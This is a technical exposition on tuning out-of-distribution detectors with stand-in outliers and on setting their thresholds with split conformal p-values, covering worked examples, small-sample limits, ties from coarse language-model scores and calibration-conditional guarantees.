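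Results for one-parameter detectors are mixed. KNN tuned on held-out classes came first on all six outlier sets for CIFAR-10, but by less than 0.1 percentage points each time. Even a single parameter can be tuned badly. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, KNN averaged 71.4% when tuned on noise and about 82.6% when tuned on either of the other stand-ins.

The rule for choosing M compares AUROCs from different detection problems, so it favours the M whose removed classes are easiest to detect. The parameters chosen with that M may not work best on real outliers. On ImageNet-200, the reported results for ASH, KNN and PLF match those for ten removed classes. No other M gave any of these three detectors a lower average AUROC on the real outliers, and removing 30 classes would have raised each average by about 0.9 points. The loss is small because M had little effect for most detectors.

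The in-distribution images in step 3 may also bias the search, because the retrained network was trained on them but has never seen the removed classes. Networks tend to be more confident on their own training images, so the search may partly favor parameters that separate training images from new ones, regardless of class.

### Stand-ins that need no extra networks

Park and colleagues imitate an unknown class without retraining the network. They take an in-distribution image of class k and mask the network's raw output for that class by setting it to minus infinity, which leaves only the outputs for the wrong classes. They then choose the α that best separates scores computed with this masking from scores computed without it.

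On CIFAR-10 this gave the same AUROC as their fixed setting, 92.5%. On CIFAR-100 it gave 79.8% instead of 81.9%, and over four datasets the average fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. The loss was larger when they combined the score with ReAct on ImageNet, where AUROC fell from 88.0% to 83.9%. Masking also can't tune a detector like KNN, because it changes the outputs but not the features.

LogitGap instead makes stand-ins for outliers from features. It draws 100 in-distribution images, mixes the features of pairs from different classes in the proportion 30 to 70, and adds random noise. On ImageNet, with a network trained on images and their captions, tuning on these stand-ins gave an N of 88. Tuning on three real outlier sets gave values from 90 to 110, and the miss rates differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because a wide range of N works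 almost equally well. The recipe also has its own settings, including the noise level, which is 0.8 for datasets with many classes and 0 for those with few.

An older suggestion is to use the classifier's own mistakes. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave a network an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training they blended the network's class probabilities p with the correct answer y:

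p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

A low c brings the blended answer closer to the truth but adds a penalty proportional to −log c. The network does best to output a low c only when its own answer is likely to be wrong, so c can serve as a measure of confidence.

DeVries and Taylor used misclassified in-distribution images to set the threshold, not to tune the score. They picked the threshold that best separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, then used it to detect outliers. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the total error was 10.6% to 12.7%, compared with 9.1% to 10.9% when they set the threshold using real outliers. The threshold based on misclassified images flagged more inputs in every test, so they call these images a conservative proxy for outliers.

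An owner with a target false alarm rate can set the threshold without stand-ins for outliers. Misclassified images could help tune the score, but they are scarce, at 35 to 54 per 1,000 for these networks. They are also draws from P, so tuning the score to flag them increases some in-distribution scores, which can raise the threshold and make real outliers harder to catch.

Other methods create artificial outliers during training, as points in the network's feature space. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a normal distribution to each class and samples from its tails. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) instead look for directions in which a class varies little, because even a small step in such a direction leads to an unusual point. They move outwards from the class average and set two limits, where the Mahalanobis distance reaches the 95th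 and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out images. Each artificial outlier is a random point between these limits, so it is neither too close to the data nor too easy to detect. An extra term in the training loss then pushes its score away from those of in-distribution images.

### Whether the stand-ins resemble real outliers

All these methods assume that parameters that work on the stand-ins will also work on the outliers that turn up later. For a dog-breed classifier, held-out breeds are reasonable stand-ins for unfamiliar breeds, but poor ones for teapots or images from a faulty camera. Mondal and colleagues conjecture that this mismatch doesn't matter much, because a detector that can recognise difficult outliers close to the data should also recognise distant ones.

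They compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on the real outliers that OpenOOD supplies. They averaged the AUROC separately over near outliers, which resemble the known classes or are hard to detect, and far outliers. The table uses their results to count how often tuning on held-out classes did better. Each row covers five detectors and two in-distribution sets.

| In-distribution sets | Supplied tuning outliers | Held-out classes better on near outliers | Held-out classes better on far outliers |
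|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (near) | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet | OpenImage-O (far) | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the two ImageNet sets, each kind of tuning did better on outliers that resembled its tuning data. Most of the gains on near outliers were below one percentage point, while PLF lost 3.4 points on far outliers for the full ImageNet (from 95.3% to 91.9%). The conjecture that tuning on difficult outliers prepares a detector for far ones looks doubtful. Mondal and colleagues describe the two kinds of tuning as generally comparable, which is fair for most one-parameter detectors.

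Artificial outliers in training can do more damage. Karzanov and Detyniecki tested VOS on four datasets and measured the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. On photographs of dogs, where the outliers were unfamiliar breeds, VOS cut the miss rate from 80% to 5%. On photographs of industrial objects, where the outliers were defective items, VOS raised it from 27.7% to 70.8%, while their own method lowered it to 23.1%. Without defective items to test on, an owner could not have known beforehand that VOS would make detection worse.

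### Why a bad stand-in leaves the false alarm rate intact

Like badly chosen proxy outliers, bad stand-ins can reduce power without distorting the false alarm rate. An extension of the running example shows how much power can be lost. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two measurements, s = w₁a + w₂b, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. On in-distribution images, a and b are independent standard normal variables. The score then has the same null distribution for any choice of weights, so a threshold of 1.645 always gives 5% false alarms.

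Real outliers raise the average of a by 2 and don't affect b. With Z for a standard normal variable, the power is:

power = Pr(Z ≥ 1.645 − 2w₁)

The owner doesn't know this and chooses the weights that give the highest AUROC on the stand-ins. These weights are proportional to how much the stand-ins raise a and b.

| Stand-ins raise a and b by | Weights w₁ and w₂ | AUROC on stand-ins | False alarm rate | Power on real outliers |
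|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 92.1% | 5% | 64% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 97.7% | 5% | 41% |
| 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 98.3% | 5% | 5% |

The detector in the bottom row had the highest AUROC in tuning, but it flags real outliers no more often than in-distribution images. A high AUROC on stand-in outliers may only mean that they are easy to detect, so choosing M or a noise level by that AUROC has the same weakness.

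With real scores, the null distribution usually changes with the parameters, so the owner has to estimate the threshold after tuning, using the original network. The calibration images must not be used for tuning, because a score fitted to them may be distributed differently on them than on fresh images. Mondal and colleagues' method needs only the training set for tuning, so all 1,000 of the owner's held-out images remain available for calibration. Logit masking and LogitGap's mixing both need some in-distribution images for tuning, so the owner could use 100 of the 1,000 for that and keep 900 for calibration.

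Karzanov and Detyniecki also use two separate sets. One guides the creation of artificial outliers throughout training. The other, the calibration set, is used only once the network is final, to compute conformal p-values. On the dog photographs, two of the three versions they tested with these p-values had an AUROC of 50% and missed every outlier at a 5% false alarm rate. They suspect that the calibration set had too few images of each breed. The guarantee doesn't prevent this failure, because a test that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms.

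## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data

With the score settled, the owner still has to turn 1,000 held-out scores into a threshold. The obvious choice is the value that 5% of them exceed. This gives a good estimate but no guarantee, and a small correction supplies the guarantee for any score and any number of held-out images. Statisticians call the corrected method split conformal inference:

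1. Split the in-distribution data at random into a training part and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Fit and tune the score on the training part, then freeze it.
3. Score the n calibration examples.
4. For a new input with score s, compute the conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

5. Flag the input if p ≤ α, where α is the target false alarm rate.

If a new in-distribution input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the same p-value with the opposite sign convention.

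### Why the bound holds

Data points are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from P are exchangeable. So are images picked without replacement from a single archive, although they are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A frozen score applies the same function to every input, so exchangeable inputs have exchangeable scores.

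The detector ranks the new score together with the n calibration scores, from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, because nothing distinguishes the new input from the calibration inputs. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the detector raises an alarm when the rank is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is α or slightly less.

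To handle ties, let each score's count be the number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high, including itself. Call a score extreme if its count is at most k. The detector raises an alarm exactly when the new score is extreme.

There can be at most k extreme scores. To see this, take the lowest of them. All the other extreme scores are at least as high, so they all contribute to its count, and its count is at most k. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 scores has the same probability q of being extreme. The expected number of extreme scores is (n + 1)q, which cannot exceed k, so:

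q ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of P or the quality of the score, so even a useless score satisfies the bound. The probability is an average over the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, so the false alarm rate with one particular set can be somewhat above or below α.

### A worked example

Suppose the owner had only 19 calibration images, with these scores:

−1.9, −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8

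| Score of the new image | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Alarm at α = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 6/20 = 30% | no |
| 1.6 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | no |
| 2.1 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | yes |

Only an image that scores above all 19 sets off an alarm, so the threshold is the highest calibration score, 1.8. In general, p ≤ α means that at most k − 1 calibration scores reach s, which is true exactly when the k-th highest calibration score lies below s. The whole procedure therefore reduces to one comparison:

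flag the input if s > the k-th highest calibration score, with k = α(n + 1) rounded down

With the full 1,000 images, α(n + 1) is 50.05, so k is 50 and the threshold is the 50th highest score. If 49 calibration scores match or exceed an image's score, its p-value is 50/1,001, or 4.995%, and it sets off an alarm. If 50 do, the p-value is 5.095% and there is no alarm. Without ties, the false alarm rate is 4.995%. The owner can keep only the threshold and discard the other 999 scores.

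The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 18 calibration images it is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a detector with a 5% target can never raise an alarm, however high an image scores. A target of 5% requires at least 19 calibration images, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) builds this limit into the threshold by adding a calibration score of infinity and taking the 1 − α quantile of the enlarged set. With fewer than 19 real scores, the 95% quantile is infinite.

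Adding images can move the false alarm rate further from the target. Between 19 and 38 images, k stays at 1, so the rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. The 39th image raises k to 2 and brings the rate back to 5%.

### Why the formula adds one

Without the two added ones, the p-value would be the share of calibration scores at or above s. This share is an unbiased estimate of the exact p-value. But Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that a test based on the unbiased estimate usually raises too many false alarms. For an in-distribution input and a score without ties, the share is equally likely to be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The false alarm rate is therefore:

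(nα rounded down + 1) / (n + 1)

With 20 calibration images and a 5% target, the false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 images it is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters. But at a target of 0.1%, the same 1,000 images give a rate of 0.2%, twice the target. With n calibration images, the rate never falls below 1/(n + 1), however strict the target.

The uncorrected p-value is zero when an image outscores all 1,000 calibration images. Such a score is good evidence that the image is unusual, but a p-value of zero is too low because about one in-distribution image in 1,001 will score this high by chance. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the new image as a member of the group it is ranked in, which keeps its p-value above zero.

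Phipson and Smyth wrote about genetics, where researchers often compare a measured effect with the effects they get after shuffling the data at random. If they test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have an uncorrected p-value of zero even when no gene has any effect. A stricter cut-off cannot remove those 30, because zero is below any cut-off.

### Keeping the calibration set separate

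The proof requires a score that treats the calibration images and the new image alike, which a score fitted to the calibration images does not do. For example, if the score is the distance to the nearest training image and the owner calibrates on the training images themselves, every calibration score is 0 because each image is its own nearest neighbour. Any new image lies at a positive distance, so it gets the smallest possible p-value. The detector therefore flags every new image, and the false alarm rate is 100%.

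With other scores, the damage is less obvious. Suppose the network's greater confidence on its training images lowers their scores by half a standard deviation on average. In the running example, a threshold set on those images would be about 1.145 instead of 1.645, and the false alarm rate would be 12.6%.

Choosing among scores after seeing the calibration results also invalidates the bound, even if no score was fitted to the calibration images. Suppose the owner has ten independent candidate scores, each following the standard normal distribution on in-distribution images. The owner calibrates all ten on the same 19 images and keeps the one with the lowest threshold, expecting it to flag the most outliers. Each threshold taken alone has an average false alarm rate of 5%, but the lowest of the ten has an average rate of 14.1%, because the 19 images happened to get low values on that score.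 With 1,000 calibration images, the lowest threshold's average rate is about 6.1%.

As with tuning, the remedy is to make the choice on images outside the calibration set.

Some detectors break the rule by design. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present nonconform, a package that adds conformal p-values to existing detectors. They warn that several detectors in PyOD, a popular library, including ECOD, COPOD and LOCI, are incompatible with the method. These detectors do not become a fixed function after training, so an input's score can depend on the other inputs scored with it.

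### From conformal prediction to deep networks

Conformal prediction was originally a method for putting error bounds on predictions. It returns the set of all labels whose score is not too high, and guarantees that this set contains the true label with, say, 95% probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the split version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, and the first book on the subject to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer in 2005. Outlier detection uses the same ranking without the labels.

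Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman adapted the idea to surveillance, where operators look for ships that move in unusual ways. Their 2012 paper, *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, describes the Conformal Anomaly Detector, which has no separate calibration set. For each new trajectory, the detector scores every trajectory, old and new, by comparing it with all the others, and then ranks the new one. The bound holds because this treats all the trajectories alike. But with 1,000 old trajectories, each new one requires 1,001 fresh scores. If the score came from a neural network, each one could require retraining the network.

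*Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) avoids this recomputation by splitting the data. Its Inductive Conformal Anomaly Detector (ICAD) compares both the calibration examples and the new input with a fixed training set, so it can compute the calibration scores once and store them. This is the five-step procedure above. On a set of vessel trajectories, the observed alarm rate matched the chosen one. The method is still used, for example in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies it to agents built on language models.

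In 2022, Kaur, Jha and colleagues, in *iDECODe*, combined ICAD with a new score for deep networks. They trained a network on in-distribution images to recognise how an image had changed after a random rotation, rescaling and shift of its corners. The network should do this well for familiar images and badly for outliers. If M(g(x)) is the network's estimate of the transformation g applied to image x, the score adds up the squared errors over m random transformations:

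s(x) = Σᵢ ‖M(gᵢ(x)) − gᵢ‖²

The random transformations preserve exchangeability because the detector draws them independently from the same distribution for each calibration image and each new input.

Kaur and colleagues trained the network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They drew five calibration sets of 1,000 images each from the remaining 5,000 and tested target false alarm rates from 5% to 50%. The average false alarm rate did not exceed the target at any of these settings.

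The table shows the share of outliers caught at a 10% false alarm rate. The two rows for a single transformation use the same score, one with conformal p-values and one without.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 55.7% | 50.5% |
| One transformation, raw score | 84.2% | 43.8% |
| One transformation, conformal p-value | 84.1% | 43.8% |
| Five transformations, conformal p-value | 93.8% | 48.7% |
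| Twenty transformations, conformal p-value | 97.1% | 51.2% |

Converting the score to a p-value made no practical difference to detection because it barely changes the ranking of inputs. The gains came from using more transformations, and on CIFAR-100 they were only enough to match the class probability.

Kaur and colleagues raise an alarm only when p is strictly below α, whereas the procedure above also raises one when p equals α. The difference matters for small calibration sets. At α = 5%, the strict rule can never raise an alarm with 19 calibration images and needs at least 20.

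### Splitting scarce data

Each image used for calibration is unavailable for training. If the owner has only 100 in-distribution images and splits them evenly, the detector learns from 50 images and its smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, which is too large for a 1% false alarm target. Kaur and colleagues faced this limit in their experiments on sound recordings. They held out 15 clips from each of five classes for calibration, and with 75 clips the smallest possible p-value is about 1.3%.

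A pretrained network avoids the problem, because all 100 images can go into the calibration set, provided none of them was in the network's training data. The nonconform package supports this under the name "detached calibration". If the score is quick to compute, Laxhammar and Falkman's original detector is another option, since it uses every example for both training and calibration and keeps the full guarantee.

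Cross-validation is a compromise between the two. The owner divides the 100 images into ten groups and trains ten detectors, each on nine of the groups. Each detector then scores the group left out of its training. This produces 100 calibration scores from detectors trained on 90 images each, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 1%. In the extreme case, each group is a single image. A bootstrap version trains each detector on a random sample drawn with replacement and uses it to score the images left out of that sample.

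This weakens the guarantee, because the calibration scores now come from several detectors and the new input is no longer treated in exactly the same way as the calibration images. In nonconform, the user can keep all ten detectors and combine their scores for each new input, or replace them with a single detector. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that neither option has the exact guarantee of a simple split. The single detector also relies on stability, meaning that leaving out a few training examples should hardly change the scores.

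The package can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that this is not a conformal method and has no finite-sample guarantee. Below 1/(n + 1), the p-value depends on the shape of the curve where there are few or no calibration scores.

When data are plentiful, the simple split is the natural choice. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate it on sensor readings from the space shuttle, using 1,000 calibration examples and a detector built from random decision trees. They set a 20% target for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than for the false alarm rate. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

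### Ties and coarse scores

The bound holds when scores tie, but ties can reduce power. Suppose the three highest of 19 calibration scores are all 0.9, and 0.9 is the highest value the score can take. A new image that also scores 0.9 has a p-value of 4/20, or 20%, because the formula includes the three tied scores in its count. No image can score higher, so none can set off an alarm at 5%.

A randomised p-value breaks ties by chance. If G calibration scores are above s, E are equal to it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1, then:

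p = (G + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1)

In the example, the p-value of an image scoring 0.9 is a random number between 0 and 20%, so the image sets off an alarm one time in four. The false alarm rate is now exactly α, and the minimum of 19 calibration images no longer applies. Laxhammar and Falkman used this version in 2012. However, the same image can set off an alarm on one occasion and pass on the next.

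Ties are rare when a score is a distance or a class probability with many decimal places, but language models often give their confidence in round numbers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, studied how this affects email filtering. They scored about 40,000 messages with each of three models. They trained BERT, a small language model, on labelled emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that a message was phishing. BERT produced 1,176 different scores, Claude 11 and GPT-4o 10.

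They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate. The conformal methods used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, and an ordinary method set its threshold at the matching quantile of a validation set. Each cell shows the false alarm rate, then the share of phishing and spam caught.

| Scorer | Validation quantile | Conformal | Conformal, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
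| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% | 1.0%, 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% | 1.1%, 80.0% |

The ordinary method gave Claude four times the permitted false alarms. Bista and colleagues stress that such thresholds have no guarantee for a finite sample, but sampling error can hardly explain so large a gap. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a true rate of 4% would have produced about 68 false alarms there, far more than the 17 permitted. More likely, many emails had a score exactly equal to the threshold, and the filter flagged all of them. The conformal rule avoids this mistake by flagging only scores strictly above its threshold. An ordinary threshold with the same strict comparison might have done nearly as well.

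Coarse scores also make the target less useful as a control. For Claude, raising the target from 1% to 5% changed nothing, because lowering the threshold to the next score would have flagged too many legitimate emails. For GPT-4o, every target from 0.1% to 1% gave the same filter, which missed over 40% of the unwanted email. Bista and colleagues would reject that filter, although it satisfies the guarantee.

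Randomising recovered much of GPT-4o's lost power, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number. The false alarm rate was 1.1%, slightly over the target, and Bista and colleagues attribute this to chance in the test set. They prefer the fixed version because an analyst who checks the same email twice should get the same answer.

A score with more distinct values would avoid the choice. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o again with some randomness in its answers. A single run produced 33 distinct values but caught only 28.5% of unwanted email, about half as much as the original ten-value score. The average of three runs had 105 distinct values and caught 73.2%. Both had a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The number of distinct values alone is therefore a poor guide to power. The number of legitimate emails that share the values near the threshold matters more, and the owner can check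 this on a validation set before choosing a score.

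## How far a single calibration set can be trusted

The 5% limit on false alarms is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn. The owner draws only one, and the detector built from it has its own false alarm rate, R. With a different 1,000 images, the 50th highest score would have been slightly higher or lower, and R would have changed with it. Bates and colleagues distinguish two promises:

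- marginal guarantee: the average of R over all possible calibration sets is at most α
- calibration-conditional guarantee: R itself is at most α, for all but a share δ of calibration sets

A δ of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. The marginal guarantee suits a company that calibrates a separate detector at each of 200 sites, because high and low false alarm rates largely cancel out across the sites. A hospital with one detector gets no such averaging, so if its calibration images happen to have low scores, it gets too many false alarms until it recalibrates.

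### The distribution of the false alarm rate

Let the threshold be the ℓ-th highest calibration score. The marginal rule sets ℓ to (n + 1)α rounded down, which is 50 for the owner's 1,000 images. If the images are independent draws from P and no scores tie, the distribution of R follows in four steps:

1. Give each calibration image its exact p-value, the probability that a fresh in-distribution input scores at least as high. The owner can't compute these values, but they are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
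2. The image with the ℓ-th highest score has the ℓ-th smallest exact p-value.
3. The detector flags any input that scores above that image. For an in-distribution input, the probability of this is the image's exact p-value, so R is the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers.
4. R is at most r when at least ℓ of the n numbers are at most r. Each of them is with probability r, so:

Pr(R ≤ r) = Σ_{j=ℓ}^{n} C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n−j)

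Differentiating this sum gives the density of R:

n! / ((ℓ − 1)! (n − ℓ)!) × r^(ℓ−1) (1 − r)^(n−ℓ)

This is the Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Neither P nor the score appears in it. Bates and colleagues credit the result to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, which concerns prediction sets. The mean and standard deviation are:

mean = ℓ/(n + 1),  standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean)/(n + 2))

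For the owner, the false alarm rate across calibration sets has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. One calibration set in twenty gives a rate above about 6.2%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that, in general, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a calibration set gives a rate far above the mean.

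| Calibration images | Rank ℓ | Middle 90% of false alarm rates | Sets with a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.3% to 14.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% |

More calibration images bring the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but they don't make it more likely to be below 5%. However many images are used, the marginal rule gives a rate above 5% for nearly half of calibration sets.

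With n calibration points and a target false alarm rate of α, the spread of the actual rate across calibration sets is roughly 1/√(nα) relative to the target, so strict targets need much more data. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with 1,600 calibration points. Under the Beta distribution, the rate exceeds a 10% target by more than a fifth (above 12%) in only about one set in 200. It exceeds a 1% target by more than half (above 1.5%) in about one set in 30.

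Rounding makes some small calibration sets safer than others. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between the average false alarm rate and the target α, which is zero when (n + 1)α is a whole number and otherwise less than 1/(n + 1). With a 5% target, 14% of calibration sets of 38 images give a false alarm rate above 5%, compared with 41% of sets of 39 images, because the gap is wide at 38 and zero at 39.

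The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution also requires independent calibration images. If the 1,000 images were 100 scenes photographed ten times each, with almost identical scores within a scene, R would vary about as much as with 100 images. Ties are less of a concern, because Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the no-ties assumption the Beta distribution becomes a bound, so ties can only lower the false alarm rate.

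### A stricter cut-off for a fixed target

To keep R below 5% with 95% confidence, the owner can use a higher threshold, which means a smaller ℓ. R exceeds α when fewer than ℓ of the n uniform numbers are at most α, so the probability of breaking the promise is a binomial probability that any spreadsheet can compute:

Pr(R > α) = Pr(Binomial(n, α) ≤ ℓ − 1)

The owner should choose the largest ℓ for which this probability is at most δ. With 1,000 images and a 5% target, the probability is 4.3% for the 39th highest score and 6.0% for the 40th, so the threshold is the 39th highest score instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 3.9% and, in the running example, lowers the power from about 64% to 59%.

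*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) calls this rule the Small-Sample Beta Correction. An older recipe in Vovk's paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. It lowers the target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 3.9 percentage points here, from 5% to 1.1%. The threshold would then be the 11th highest score. The recipe is valid but stricter than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the fact that rates near 5% vary less than rates near 50%.

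The 95% applies to the procedure, not to one owner's particular images. About one in twenty owners who follow the rule will get a detector with a false alarm rate above 5%, and they can't tell from their calibration scores that this has happened.

Even a detector with R below 5% can raise more than 5 false alarms on the next 100 in-distribution images. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the observed rate depends on two finite samples. The calibration set fixes the underlying rate, and the test set adds noise to the observed rate. Zwart extends the correction to cover both. One simulation used prediction sets, whose error rate follows the same Beta distribution. The target error rate was 10%, and each calibrated rule was tested on its next 100 cases. With 500 calibration examples, the marginal rule used the 50th highest score and made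 more than 10 errors in 42% of runs. The corrected rule used the 34th highest score and made more than 10 errors in 9.5% of runs, within the 10% of runs that Zwart allowed.

Randomised p-values let a detector work with very few calibration images, but they don't solve this problem. With only ten, an image that scores above all of them would set off an alarm with probability 55%. The false alarm rate would average exactly 5% across calibration sets, but one set in twenty would give a rate above 14%. Deng and Fu (2026) conclude in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that randomisation removes the coarse grid of possible p-values but not the uncertainty from calibration, so it doesn't generally replace a larger set.

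### How many images to set aside

The strictest possible threshold is the highest calibration score. With ℓ = 1, the probability that R exceeds α is (1 − α)^n, because all n uniform numbers must then be above α. A calibration-conditional guarantee is therefore possible only if:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Zwart states an equivalent condition. For a 5% target false alarm rate and 95% confidence, the calibration set needs at least 59 images, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee. Vovk's recipe would require about 600.

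At these minimum sizes, an input sets off an alarm only if it scores higher than every calibration image. With 59 images, the average false alarm rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, which is a third of the owner's target. The last column of the table therefore gives roughly how many images are needed for the stricter cut-off to have an average rate of four fifths of the target.

| Target α | Minimum, marginal guarantee | Minimum, 95% confidence | Average rate at four fifths of α, 95% confidence |
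|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 1,150 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 60,000 |

The last column amounts to a rule of thumb that about 60/α calibration images are enough for a reasonably efficient guarantee. The efficiency depends on how many of these images are expected to score above the ideal threshold, and about 60 are enough. The owner's 1,000 images come close to meeting this rule for a 5% target. For a 1% target, they are enough for the guarantee, but the cut-off is the 5th highest score and the average false alarm rate is only 0.5%, well below the target.

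### Thresholds chosen after seeing the scores

The guarantee for the 39th highest score holds only if the owner fixes the 5% target before looking at the scores, and many owners would rather look first. Suppose the owner sees that few calibration images score above 2.1 and puts the threshold there, or tries targets of 5%, 2% and 1% and keeps the one with the most convenient number of alarms. For each target alone, the guarantee has at most a 5% chance of failing, but the chance that it fails for at least one target is higher, and the owner might choose that target.

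Bates and colleagues solve this with bounds that hold for every threshold at once. Let U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎ be n independent uniform random numbers in increasing order. Their general theorem starts from any increasing list of numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ that satisfies:

Pr(U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁, U₍₂₎ ≤ b₂, …, U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ) ≥ 1 − δ

The adjustment replaces each conformal p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, but leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the adjusted p-values are valid at every cut-off simultaneously.

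The proof uses the fact that U₍ᵢ₎ is the false alarm rate of a detector whose threshold is the i-th highest calibration score. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n of these rates are within their bounds bᵢ. If the owner flags adjusted p-values of t or less, the threshold is the i-th highest score for the largest i with bᵢ ≤ t. The false alarm rate is then at most bᵢ, which is at most t. This holds for every t, so it doesn't matter when or why the owner chose t.

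The same bounds apply to raw scores. If j calibration images score at or above a threshold, its false alarm rate is at most b₍ⱼ₊₁₎. About 18 of the owner's 1,000 images should score above 2.1. The Simes version described below then gives a bound of 3.1% with 95% confidence, compared with about 2.7% if the owner had fixed the threshold at 2.1 before seeing any scores. Bates and colleagues plot this bound at every threshold for a detector calibrated on 1,000 simulated points. With 90% confidence, flagging scores above 0.5 gives that detector a false alarm rate below 2.5%.

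### Four ways to compute the bounds

Many lists of numbers satisfy the theorem, and Bates and colleagues compare four of them. Outlier detection needs bounds that are tight for small i, where the useful thresholds are.

The DKWM bound, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same margin everywhere:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 1 if that is smaller

For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This is small for a p-value of 50% but large for one of 0.1%, which becomes 4.4%. Bates and colleagues overstate this effect in their example with 90% confidence, where they put the smallest adjusted p-value above 10% but their formula gives 4.0%.

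The Simes bound comes from a generalisation of an inequality used in multiple testing. With their recommended setting, it simplifies to:

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × Π_{r=0}^{i−2} (n/2 − r)/(n − r)]^(2/n)

For i = 1 the product is empty and equals 1, so b₁ is 1 − δ^(2/n), which is 0.6% in the owner's case. The Simes bound is tight for the smallest p-values because it doesn't constrain the large ones, setting bᵢ to 1 for roughly the upper half of the ranks.

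The asymptotic bound makes the margin proportional to the standard deviation of each U₍ᵢ₎, which shrinks towards both ends:

bᵢ = i/n + c √(i(n − i)/n³), or 1 if that is smaller

c = [−ln(−ln(1 − δ)) + 2 ln ln n + ½ ln ln ln n − ½ ln π] / √(2 ln ln n)

For the owner, c is 3.35. Because c grows extremely slowly with n, the margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. But this bound reaches the stated confidence only in the limit of large n.

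At each small i, the Monte Carlo bound takes the lower of the Simes bound and a version of the asymptotic bound with an adjustable c. To choose c, a computer draws many sets of n uniform random numbers and finds the smallest c for which the combined bounds hold in a fraction 1 − δ of the sets. This restores the finite-sample guarantee. Bates and colleagues report that this calculation takes a few seconds on a personal computer for 10,000 calibration points and 90% confidence.

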